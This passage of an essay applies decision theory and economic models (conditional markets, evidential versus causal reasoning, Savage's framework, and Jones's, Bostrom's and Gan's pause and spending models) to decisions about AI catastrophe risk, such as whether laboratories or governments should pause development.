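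One commenter on the post gives an example of how odd the conditional answer can get. Suppose someone expects people to reach another planet in 50 years unless an economic disaster delays them. The worse the disaster she fears, the later her date. But once the disaster is bad enough to count as a catastrophe, the question excludes it, and her date suddenly jumps to an earlier one.

A survey that words its question this way may get answers of 50 years from people who ignore war and 29 years from people who take the condition literally, even if they all agree with Alice. Removing the war is also harder in practice than in the example. Another commenter points out that the same political developments and technical progress might affect both AGI and war, in which case it isn't clear what else should change when the war is removed. The simplest fix is to ask for the date in a world where nuclear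 war can't happen, and to describe that world.

### Why conditional markets return the evidential figure

The economist Robin Hanson writes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the idea of using markets to advise on decisions goes back to an article he published in 1999. He later named its application to government "futarchy". Traders buy contracts on an outcome, and the market cancels every trade and returns the money unless a particular policy is adopted. A second market does the same for the alternative, and the decision-maker compares the two prices.

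Nobody could collect on human extinction, so suppose the contract pays $1 for a serious AI accident, and that the risks in the pause example are risks of such an accident. A trader who buys the contract conditional on a pause gets paid only in worlds where a pause happens, and 80% of those worlds are cooperative. The contract is therefore worth 4.4 cents to her. If she paid 8 cents because the risk under an imposed pause is 8%, she would lose 3.6 cents on average each time the trade stood. The contract conditional on no pause is worth 13.6 cents.

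Surveys don't penalize people in this way, but an expert asked for the risk "if a pause happens by 2028" should still answer 4.4%, because that is what the words mean. Others will imagine imposing a pause and answer 8%. The Delphi experts who estimated risks with and without mitigations could have done either, so part of the gap they reported may reflect other features of worlds where governments adopt mitigations. A survey can easily ask for the interventional figure by describing a pause that a court orders regardless of what anyone wants, but nobody can reward the experts for accuracy if no court issues the order.

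In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the evidential figure makes these markets unsuitable for decisions. Suppose traders think Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk as chief executive, but have heard a rumour that the chair of its board has come to hate him. If she fired him, they would believe the rumour and expect her to harm the company in other ways. Tesla shares would then have a lower price in the market that depends on his being fired, even though firing him would help. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had made the general point ten years earlier.

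Dynomight uses an example with two coins to argue that promising to do whatever the market favours doesn't avoid the problem. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Whichever coin has the more expensive contract gets flipped, and its contract pays $1 for heads. If the truth about coin B is likely to come out before the market closes, people will pay nearly $1 for its contract. They win if it always lands heads, and if it always lands tails, its price collapses, coin A gets flipped instead, and they get their money back. So the worse coin has the higher price. When Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment, traders bid coin B far above coin A.

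Hanson accepts this result but denies that it is fundamental. In his view, the bias appears only when someone decides using information that came out after prices were set. In Bailey's experiment, the closing prices, set after everyone knew about coin B, were correct. Hanson would let people with inside information trade, and would announce the time of the decision just before it is made. If nobody knows when the decision will be made, he would run a separate market before each possible date, with "wait and decide later" as an option.

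Hanson is right that the flaw can be fixed. If officials who knew the world was racing could trade, the two contracts in the pause example would move to 14 and 16 cents, and the 2-cent difference would be the true effect. But a decision about an AI pause would follow the sequence he warns against, because a government would decide over months, using intelligence that it would not let its officials trade on. If it did let them trade, an official who could influence the decision might push for whichever policy made her own contracts pay.

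### Lotteries, shares and rival forecasters

The most direct remedy is to make the decision at random occasionally and let trades stand only when that happens. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* suggests doing so one time in a thousand. The rest of the time, the decision-maker cancels every trade and chooses freely, using the prices as a guide. A random decision is not evidence of a cooperative world, so traders would price the contracts at 8 and 10 cents.

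Traders won't do research for a market that is almost always cancelled, so a $10,000 subsidy would have to become $10 million, paid one time in a thousand. The post argues that an insurer could take on that risk for little more than $10,000, but commenters doubt that traders would find such rare payouts as attractive as regular ones. The method also works only if the decision-maker agrees to it, and a citizen who wants to know what would happen if her government imposed a pause can't make the government hold a lottery.

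The lottery will also sometimes pick the wrong policy. If the random decision is a coin toss, a government that ought to pause has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being prevented from pausing. If the 8% and 10% were risks of human extinction, this would add 0.001 percentage points of risk, or about 80,000 expected deaths. The lottery could still be worthwhile if the market corrected a bigger mistake. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests a less harmful version: randomly reject about 5% of the proposals one was going to adopt, since failing to make a change usually does less harm than making a bad one. He admits that this corrects only the estimate for *not* adopting a proposal. One reader questions whether it does even that unless the market pays out only on the random rejections.

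A government that consults a single expert sees what happens only under the policy it chooses, so an expert who wrongly claimed that a pause would be disastrous might never be found out. According to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), researchers have established that the usual scoring rules can't guarantee honest forecasts for every option if the decision-maker always picks the one with the best forecast. The standard way to restore honesty is to give every option some chance of being chosen, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that the decision-maker must then sometimes pick an option she expects to be worse. It proposes scoring experts on something she will observe whatever she decides. For an AI pause, this might be the result of a safety test already under way, but the test might not predict catastrophe well.

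Another solution is to pay the expert in shares. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, consider a firm that always follows its adviser's recommendation. If he owns part of the firm, he wants it to choose well. If the firm also offers him more shares at a range of prices, the number he buys shows how well he expects it to do. Because his recommendation determines the firm's choice, his purchase reflects what he expects that choice to cause. But they prove that such a scheme can reward honesty only about which option is best and how good it is on average. It can't also reward him for an honest probability of a particular outcome, because he would then recommend options whose outcomes were easy to predict. A government could use the scheme to learn that it should pause, but not that a pause would leave an 8% risk of catastrophe.

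In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson has several forecasters compete for a fixed reward, so that one gains only what another loses. This removes their incentive to steer the decision, and the decision-maker can simply choose the option she prefers, but she has to find more than one forecaster who knows the subject.

### Two laboratories that think alike

The person making the decision also has to choose between the two readings. Under evidential decision theory, she uses P(D | a) and chooses the option that would be the best news. Under causal decision theory, she counts only what an option would bring about, so she uses the average over the background instead. Glymour and Meek (1994) argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* that much of the dispute between the two camps is over whether to condition on an event or on an action that brings it about. In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*,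 Hitchcock (2015) extended their approach to stranger cases, such as people who consult crystal balls.

Suppose two laboratories are each deciding today, in secret, whether to train a dangerous model. Their directors have the same training, read the same reports and weigh reasons in the same way, so each thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will do as she does. The risk is 4% if both wait, 8% if one proceeds and 12% if both do. Each director counts a catastrophe as −100 and the advantages of proceeding as +5:

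| | The other waits | The other proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **This laboratory waits** | −4 | −8 |
| **This laboratory proceeds** | −8 + 5 = −3 | −12 + 5 = −7 |

On evidential decision theory, waiting is worth 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × (−8) = −4.4 and proceeding is worth 0.9 × (−7) + 0.1 × (−3) = −6.6, so each director should wait. The same holds whenever she thinks the chance that the other will match her choice is above 62.5%.

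Causal decision theory recommends proceeding instead. One director's choice can't affect the other's, so she should assign the same probability to the other waiting when she evaluates each of her options. If that probability is 50%, waiting is worth −6 and proceeding −5. Proceeding is better by 1 in each column, so it is also ahead by 1 at any other probability.

The theories disagree because they attribute different amounts of the risk to her choice. The risk is 11.6% on learning that she proceeds and 4.4% on learning that she waits, a difference of 7.2 points, but waiting causes a drop of only 4 points. Since the advantages of proceeding are worth 5 points of risk, she should wait according to evidential decision theory and proceed according to causal decision theory. The engineer who counted her like-minded colleagues' departures as part of the risk "if she resigns" was reasoning evidentially.

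The best argument for waiting is that directors who wait do better. Over many such pairs, those who wait average −4.4 and those who proceed average −6.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the same kind of argument as the main reason for taking only one box in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a person can take either a closed box alone or both that box and another containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the person would take that box alone. People who take one box usually leave with the million. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that anyone who left with a million could have left with $1,000 more.

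Their best argument is that a friend who knew the other laboratory's decision would want the director to proceed, whether that decision was to wait or to proceed. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow (2021) describes two boxes that always hold the same amount as each other. Each holds $100 if a reliable predictor foresaw that you would take the left one, and $10 if it foresaw that you would take the right. Evidential theory requires you to take the left box, even though you would get just as much from the right one. Gallow's diagnosis is that you control how confident you are that there is $100 in front of you, and mistake this for control over whether it is there. An evidential theorist can answer that you lose nothing by taking the left box and that people who take it do leave richer. That answer doesn't work for the laboratories, because each director gives up something by waiting.

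Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends the causal verdict for choices like this one. He compares them to voting in a large election, where like-minded people tend to vote or stay home together, but one person's vote doesn't cause the others to vote. He also points out that the standard versions of these problems assume that most people's real motives are absent. If a predictor simulated a person's thoughts almost perfectly, Neal thinks causal theory would recommend taking one box, because she couldn't tell whether she was the simulation, whose choice determines what goes into the box. Two directors with similar training are much less alike than a person and such a simulation.

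Real laboratories also watch one another. If waiting openly would raise the chance that the other laboratory waits by more than 25 percentage points, waiting is also the right choice under causal theory. A director who accepts causal theory therefore has a reason to commit publicly before the other laboratory decides, but not to wait in secret once she can no longer influence anyone.

### When a person's own reasons settle the matter

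A president deciding whether to order a pause may be able to avoid this dispute. Outsiders treat her order as a sign of a cooperative world, but she has already read the reports that prompted it, just as the laboratory director had already seen her own test results. Suppose the reports have left her 70% sure that the world is cooperative. She learns nothing more about it from her decision, so she can put the risk at 5.6% with a pause (0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 14%) and 7.6% without one, a difference of 2 points on either reading. If someone reads about her decision in a newspaper, their estimate of the risk can still go from 13.6% to 4.4%.

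The philosopher Ellery Eells used this idea to defend evidential decision theory. As Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, explains the argument, a background condition can affect what a person does only through her beliefs and desires. Let T be a full description of them. Once she knows T, the background makes no difference to how likely she is to act, so her act is no evidence about the background:

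P(k | a, T) = P(k | T)

The two readings then agree, which gives some support to Ramsey's remark that a person's present choice gives her no evidence about the past. It would also lead the director who follows evidential decision theory to proceed. When she notices that she is inclined to wait, she might become 80% sure that the other director is inclined to wait too. If actually waiting adds nothing to that evidence, waiting is worth −4.8 and proceeding is worth −3.8.

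Critics doubt that people know their own beliefs and desires this well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency that makes her eat bananas and also gives her migraines. She grabs breakfast on the way to work and never notices a craving. Her chance of a migraine is about 65% on days when she eats a banana and 12% on days when she doesn't, but it would be 26% either way if someone else chose her breakfast. Because she can't detect what moves her, choosing a banana is still evidence that she will get a migraine. A president may likewise not realise that her country's mood has shaped her decision. But if Cheryl knew that the deficiency hadn't influenced her choice this morning, choosing the banana would not be evidence of a migraine, and the theories would agree again.

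Eells also assumed that the background doesn't noticeably change *how* a person reasons from her beliefs and desires to a choice. This is doubtful for the two laboratories, which are linked because their directors weigh reasons in the same way. A director could know all her own beliefs and desires and still learn something about the other director from seeing which choice her own reasoning leads to.

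Simon Huttegger tried to repair the argument by having people learn their own beliefs and desires gradually as they deliberate, using Skyrms's model. With this method, evidential theorists reach the same answer as causal theorists in Newcomb's problem. Khan tested it on a version of Death in Damascus in which fleeing costs a little. Someone who follows evidential theory without Huttegger's method stays put, because she expects to meet Death wherever she goes and staying avoids the cost of fleeing. Under Joyce's causal theory, she ends up with a 47.4% chance of fleeing. Khan shows that Huttegger's method doesn't reliably make the two theories agree, because the result depends on exactly how the person learns about herself during deliberation.

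In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to making the readings agree by defining every real choice as an intervention. In Pearl's sense, an intervention is a cause that is independent of the background, but a person's character and circumstances may fully determine her choice and it would still be hers. If a random twitch made a president sign the order, the twitch would be independent of the background, but she wouldn't have chosen to sign.

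Schwarz also describes a problem that Reuben Stern found for people who are unsure how the world works. Suppose the president thinks two theories are equally likely. On one, there is a 90% chance that she will freely order a pause and a 90% chance of catastrophe. On the other, both chances are 10%. The order doesn't affect the chance of catastrophe under either theory. But if she treats her own order as evidence, she becomes 90% confident in the first theory, and her probability of catastrophe rises from 50% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. She would then avoid ordering the pause because of a link that she knows isn't causal. Stern's solution is to work out the value of the order under each theory and weight the results by how likely she thought each theory was before she considered giving the order. Schwarz points out that once she does this, she no longer needs to think of her choice as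 an intervention.

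## Decision models in which choices change the odds of catastrophe

Once a director has estimated the risk of catastrophe for each of her options, she still has to weigh those risks against what she stands to gain. The statistician Leonard Savage set out the best-known way of doing this in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His model gives her the wrong answer if she assumes that her choice doesn't affect whether a catastrophe happens.

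### Savage's eggs

In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. Whether that egg is good or rotten is a *state* of the world, which the cook is unsure about. The omelette she ends up with is a *consequence*. An *act* is a list of which consequence goes with which state:

| | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| **Break it into the bowl** | Six-egg omelette | No omelette |
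| **Break it into a saucer** | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| **Throw it away** | Five-egg omelette | Five-egg omelette |

The value of an act f is the average value of its consequences, weighted by the probability of each state:

U(f) = Σ P(s) u(f(s))

Suppose the egg has a 10% chance of being rotten, each egg in the omelette is worth 1, and having to wash the saucer reduces the total by 0.2. Throwing the egg away is worth 5, using the bowl is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and using the saucer is worth 0.9 × 5.8 + 0.1 × 4.8 = 5.7, so the cook should use the saucer.

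She uses the same 10% for all three acts. This assumes act–state independence, which means that the probabilities of the states of the world do not depend on which act she chooses. The assumption holds for eggs because where someone cracks an egg does not affect whether it is rotten.

In Savage's model, only states and groups of states have probabilities, so there are no option-credences (probabilities for the agent's own choices). There is also no overall probability that the cook will end up without an omelette, because that depends on what she does.

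### Catastrophe in the wrong place

Now suppose the director draws up a similar table for her laboratory, with survival and catastrophe as the states. The 1 stands for the benefits people would enjoy from the new model before the catastrophe:

| | Humanity survives | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Proceed** | 100 | 1 |
| **Wait** | 95 | 0 |

Proceeding is better in both columns, so decision theorists say that it *dominates* waiting. If she gives catastrophe the same probability p in both rows, the expected value of proceeding is higher by 5 − 4p, which is positive whatever p is. Someone might argue that if AI is going to kill us, we may as well enjoy it first, and if it isn't, delay only makes us worse off.

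But the risk of catastrophe is 12% if she proceeds and 4% if she waits. Proceeding is therefore worth 0.88 × 100 + 0.12 × 1 = 88.1, and waiting is worth 0.96 × 95 = 91.2. The argument from the table is wrong because it leaves out the main benefit of waiting, which is that it lowers the chance of catastrophe.

Cicero's *On Fate* records an ancient version of this mistake, which the Greeks called the idle argument. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to, the doctor can't help, so calling one is pointless. Richard Jeffrey discussed a Cold War version in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). If war comes, it is better to be "red than dead", and if peace lasts, a country without nuclear weapons saves money, so disarming seems better either way. The argument leaves out the possibility that the weapons deter war.

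Joyce gives a more everyday case in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). You park in a rough neighbourhood, and a stranger offers to guard your car for $10. People who refuse come back to a smashed windscreen, which costs $400 to replace, and people who pay find their cars intact. Whether or not someone smashes your windscreen, you would rather have the $10, so by the dominance argument you should refuse, even though you would save $10 and lose $400.

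Dominance is a sound reason to choose an act when the states are independent of it. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about which kind of independence this requires, as they did over the two like-minded laboratories. But they agree that dominance is not a sound reason in the cases of the car and this director, because paying brings about the better state in the first case and waiting does in the second.

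### States that the choice can't change

One repair keeps Savage's formula and changes the columns. The director replaces "survival" and "catastrophe" with descriptions of what would happen under each option, which her choice doesn't affect:

| What would happen | Probability | Proceed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives either way | 88% | 100 | 95 |
| Only waiting avoids catastrophe | 8% | 1 | 95 |
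| Only proceeding avoids catastrophe | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| Catastrophe either way | 4% | 1 | 0 |

Proceeding no longer dominates, because it is far worse in the second row. The averages are again 88.1 and 91.2.

The repair requires her to have credences about what would happen under options she won't take. If each option can end in either survival or catastrophe, every extra option doubles the number of states, so ten options need 1,024. She doesn't have to get every row right, though. If she thought there was a 3% chance that only proceeding would avoid catastrophe, the other rows would have to be 85%, 11% and 1% to fit risks of 12% and 4%, but both options would be worth the same as before.

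If luck plays a part in how an AI system turns out, there may also be no fact about whether proceeding would lead to catastrophe. The director can then use states that give the *chance* of catastrophe under each option, as Joyce's hypotheses K do.

This repair still assigns no probabilities to the decision-maker's own choices. It also leaves no room for p(doom), because catastrophe is now a consequence, and the model assigns probabilities only to statements such as "catastrophe would follow if we proceeded".

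### Probabilities that depend on the act

The director can instead keep the two simple columns and use different probabilities in each row. Peter Fishburn's model of 1964, which Spohn favoured, works this way:

U(a) = Σ P_a(s) u(a, s)

P_a is the set of probabilities for act a, so the probability of catastrophe is 12% in one row and 4% in the other. These probabilities can be evidential or interventional, and the model doesn't specify which. It assigns no probabilities to the agent's own options. Spohn thought it also removed a restriction in Savage's model, where the value of a consequence can't depend on the state in which it occurs. That restriction matters for catastrophes because a billion dollars is worth much less in a ruined world.

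Jeffrey's own solution was to put everything on the same footing. As Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, explains, Jeffrey treated acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, on the grounds that a human agent is part of nature. One probability function covers them all, and the value of an act uses ordinary conditional probabilities:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) u(a, s)

This does bring option-credences back, since "we proceed" is now a proposition like any other. They don't affect the director's comparison of proceeding with waiting, but they do affect the value she assigns to doing one or the other. If she thinks there is a 75% chance she will proceed, "we proceed or we wait" is worth 0.75 × 88.12 + 0.25 × 91.2 = 88.89. In his model of deliberation, Skyrms used the same kind of average as the value of the status quo.

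R. Duncan Luce and David Krantz proposed an intermediate model in 1971. Each option in their model has its own event, and has consequences only within that event. Going by car and going by plane, for example, each have their own set of possible outcomes. Options can be combined, and the value of a combination depends on how probable each event is relative to the other. If one event is "the laboratory trains the model", that probability is an option-credence, so Spohn rejected Luce and Krantz's model as well as Jeffrey's.

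Whichever model she uses, the director has to be careful about what she lists as an option. Schwarz imagines a walker who finds a bush that may bear blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. If "eat a blueberry" counts as an option, it looks safe even to someone who is almost sure the berries are poisonous. "Build a safe superintelligence" misleads in the same way. It carries hardly any risk by definition, so it will rank above every alternative, but the laboratory can only build a system that may or may not turn out to be safe.

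### Effort that changes the odds

Economists came to the same problem through insurance. In 1972 Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished *self-insurance*, which makes a loss smaller, from *self-protection*, which makes it less likely. A sprinkler that limits the damage from a fire is self-insurance, and repairing faulty wiring is self-protection. Someone with wealth w who spends x on self-protection against a loss L has an expected utility of

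(1 − p(x)) u(w − x) + p(x) u(w − x − L)

where p(x) is the probability of the loss after spending x. If every dollar is worth the same to her, the best amount is where

−p′(x) × L = 1

Here −p′(x) is how much one more dollar lowers the probability. With a loss of $100, she should keep spending as long as one more dollar removes more than one percentage point of risk. This rule doesn't depend on the level of risk. She should stop at a 50% risk if the next dollar would remove only half a point, but continue at a 3% risk if it would remove a point and a half. The level does matter if she values dollars more when she is poor, because she has paid for the precautions even if the loss still happens.

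Jacques Drèze had been working since 1961 on a version in which nobody else can see the effort. Insurers call this *moral hazard*: people with full insurance take less care. In Drèze's model, a person can bring about any probabilities in some set, and values a bet f by the best of them:

V(f) = max Σ p(s) u(f(s)), over all p in the set

Drèze inferred which probabilities a person can bring about from whether she wants to know the stakes in advance. A student who hears before an exam that passing will win her a prize can study harder, but the news is useless to her afterwards. The cook in Savage's example can't change whether her egg is rotten, so she has no such reason to want early notice.

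Both approaches require an estimate of how effort changes the odds, which is much harder to get for AI than for fires, but neither needs option-credences. They also show why a laboratory may choose badly even with good estimates. If waiting lowers the risk by 8 percentage points, and the loss is 100 from a catastrophe and 5 from the delay, waiting is worthwhile for society because it reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 8. A company that counts only half of that loss gains 4 from waiting but still loses 5 from the delay, so it proceeds.

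### How much danger is growth worth?

In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that a journal published in 2024, the economist Charles Jones asks how long society should use a technology that makes it richer and might end it. Using AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). Here g is the extra growth and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. It is worth carrying on as long as

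δ × v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts this at about 6 for Americans today and assumes that AI would bring 10% growth. The value of a year of life rises as people get richer, so at some point they have too much to lose.

Society should start using AI if the risk is 1% a year, because 1% × 6 is less than 10%, but not if the risk is 2%, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%. The threshold is about 1.7%. At 1%, how long society should keep using AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, society should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster (a curvature of 2 in the standard formula), it should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%.

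Jones also works out the largest one-time risk that would be worth taking:

| Curvature of utility | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When the curvature is 2 or 3, longer lives change the answer much more than infinite wealth does. Jones says this is because longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", while people eventually have little use for more consumption.

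Jones takes the risk as given, and society can lower it only by using AI less. The choice depends on how much risk using AI adds, which equals the total risk in this model because the alternative carries no AI risk. If a rival would create a 4% risk even if society held back, and holding back was otherwise just as attractive, the acceptable total risk with a curvature of 2 would rise from 4.9% to 1 − 0.96 × 0.951, or 8.7%. The acceptable *extra* risk would change only slightly, from 4.9 to 4.7 percentage points.

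Jones leaves out safety work. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the option of pausing to do safety work, and also includes economic growth that doesn't come from AI. That growth weakens the case for accepting large risks, because society gives up less by doing without AI.

### How much to spend on lowering the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to pay for protection. Society spends x on safety over about ten years, and then faces a single extinction risk δ(x). The best amount satisfies

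u′(c) = −δ′(x) β V

The left side is the value of one more dollar of consumption. On the right, V is the value of the lives people will have if they survive, β discounts that value because it lies in the future, and −δ′(x) is how much one more dollar lowers the risk. This is again Ehrlich and Becker's rule, which contains the slope of the risk but not its level.

To get numbers, Jones assumes a risk of 1% without any spending. Half of that can be removed, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption. On these assumptions society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

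| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% without spending | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% without spending | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |

The initial risk alone does not determine how much spending is justified, though the first three rows make it look that way. In Jones's equations, the initial risk appears only multiplied by the share of it that can be removed. A 1% risk of which half is removable justifies the same spending as a 50% risk of which one hundredth is removable, because in both cases the risk can fall by half a percentage point. Doubling the initial risk raises the spending only because Jones holds the removable share fixed,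 which doubles the amount of risk that spending can remove.

In the last row, the best amount to spend is lower because safety work is very effective, so society finishes the worthwhile part of it sooner. When safety work is ineffective enough, the best amount is zero. In Jones's baseline, spending would still be worthwhile if it were half as effective, but not if it were a fifth as effective or if the initial risk were 0.1%. Jones ran ten million simulations with risks between 0 and 2% and a wide range of effectiveness. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations.

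Anyone who puts a published p(doom) into this model has to check how much spending on precautions the estimate already assumes. Jones's 1% is the risk with no spending. An expert who agreed with that figure but expected society to spend the baseline amount would report 0.67%. A government that entered 0.67% as the initial risk would then spend too little, because it would count the same precautions twice.

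### When to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares AI to surgery for a fatal illness, since everyone alive will die of something without it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing. If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, launching it raises existing people's life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

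The more useful version lets them wait while safety research lowers the risk. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r, it is p₀e^(−rt) after t years. The best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ is the rate with it (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best time is now. Rearranging it gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile, (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r):

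| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is | Wait if it starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In this model, the acceptable risk depends on how fast the risk is falling. At a 20% risk, it is best to launch at once if the risk is falling by 1% a year, but to wait more than two years if it is halving every year. Each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during another year of waiting, so that year has to lower the risk by more than about 2.5 percentage points. The starting level also matters because progress is proportional. A 10% improvement takes five points off a 50% risk but only half a point off a 5% risk.

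The best time to wait before launch also depends on people's values. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait grows from 8 months to 2.6 years if people discount the future by 3% a year. With the same discounting, it drops to zero if life after the launch would be twice as good.

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a system is ready, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore favours developing the technology quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could push the work into secrecy or let computing power accumulate, making a later jump more abrupt.

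The model counts only people alive today. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that concern for future generations could justify very long delays, since they lose everything if humanity dies out. The model also has one decision-maker and no rivals. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, but readers could easily mistake the 97% for a recommendation.

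Binder (2021) found in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* that taking a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In the model, people who care only about their own survival should gamble even more, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. People may respond to better safety by taking more risks, which is a form of moral hazard.

### Newer models of pausing and racing

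How fast safety research reduces the danger is also the main unknown in Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The economist Li Gan models the danger per month as

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

F is how capable the best AI is. The first term is the danger of using a system that capable, and the second is the danger of moving to a stronger one. S is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. Gan starts from a 75% risk of catastrophe over 18 months of full-speed development, a figure from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Policy can then change how much computing power goes into safety, and when.

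Gan asks whether a regulator can guarantee both a limit on the monthly danger and, in case a rival catches up, a delay of no more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's danger would be about 57 times the limit. With all computing power devoted to safety research, halving the danger takes 2.9 months, so getting under the limit takes at least 17.2 months. If the system started out half as dangerous, the laboratory would need one fewer halving, or 14.3 months in total. If safety research were half as productive, it would need 34.4 months, more than the 30 the deadline allows. An error in estimating the productivity of safety research therefore changes the time needed more than an equally large error in estimating the danger.

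Both promises are impossible to keep if research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's central estimate. At 69%, the laboratory can keep them by spending a year on safety alone and then following its original development schedule, which leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. Replacing the initial 75% with 25%, 10% or 5% doesn't change either threshold, but this is partly because Gan adjusts the limit in proportion. Gan chose the central estimate to fit the AI Futures Project's judgement that a safety regime could cut the risk to about 40%.

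In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a second country is six months behind the leading one and keeps racing. Some rules that lower the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe then raise the world's chance of one, because they let the second country catch up when AI is most dangerous. If both countries agree to pause, each must be able to catch the other cheating in time. This gets harder as chips accumulate, because a secret project could then reach the frontier sooner. In Gan's example, the agreement can hold for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. By comparison, the AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause.

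*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each decide when to stop scaling up. The danger is a known function of how advanced the leading company is, and it ends once both companies stop. Each company compares the percentage by which further scaling would raise its profits with the risk of going further, ignoring the risk already run. If a year of scaling would add 5% to profits and carry a 3% risk, the company continues. At a 6% risk it would rather stop, provided that its rival stops too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor joined. "I think so," he replied, and Amodei agreed.

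Neither company goes beyond this point if each can see at once that the other has stopped, but if they learn this slowly enough, both may race until disaster is certain. Better monitoring doesn't always help at first, because a company that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. Policy here lowers the overall risk by changing what the companies know about each other, while each step remains as dangerous as before.

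None of these models contains a probability for the decision-maker's own choice, so none of them uses an unconditional p(doom).

### Level and difference

The common pattern is easiest to see in a simple case. Suppose survival is worth V if the laboratory proceeds and V − k if it waits, and that a catastrophe is worth nothing. If the risks are p_a and p_b, waiting is better by

(p_a − p_b) × V − (1 − p_b) × k

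The first term is how much waiting lowers the risk, multiplied by what is at stake. The second is the value lost to the delay, multiplied by the chance of survival after waiting, because people bear that loss only if they survive. With the director's figures this gives 0.08 × 100 − 0.96 × 5 = 3.2. Subtracting the 0.12 that proceeding gains from its small consolation in a catastrophe leaves 3.08, the difference between 91.2 for waiting and 88.12 for proceeding.

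The level of risk enters only through the 1 − p_b in the second term. With the values in the director's table, waiting has to lower the risk by this much to be worthwhile:

| Risk if the laboratory proceeds | Reduction that waiting must achieve |
|---|---|
| 2% | Impossible |
| 6% | 5.0 points |
| 12% | 4.8 points |
| 50% | 3.2 points |
| 90% | 1.5 points |

Two directors who put the risk at 12% and 50% therefore need fairly similar evidence about what waiting would achieve. Both should wait if they think it would lower the risk by 8 points, and proceed if they think it would lower it by 1 point. The loss from delaying matters just as much. If that loss were 10 instead of 5, an 8-point reduction from 12% would no longer be enough. A director will usually improve her decision more by studying what a delay would achieve and what would be lost than by refining her p(doom).

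The first row is an exception because a delay can't remove more risk than there is. On these values, waiting can be worthwhile only if the risk of proceeding is above about 5%, so at 2% even a delay that made AI perfectly safe would not be worthwhile. A low enough p(doom) is therefore enough to rule out waiting, but whether waiting is worthwhile at a high p(doom) also depends on how much risk it would remove.

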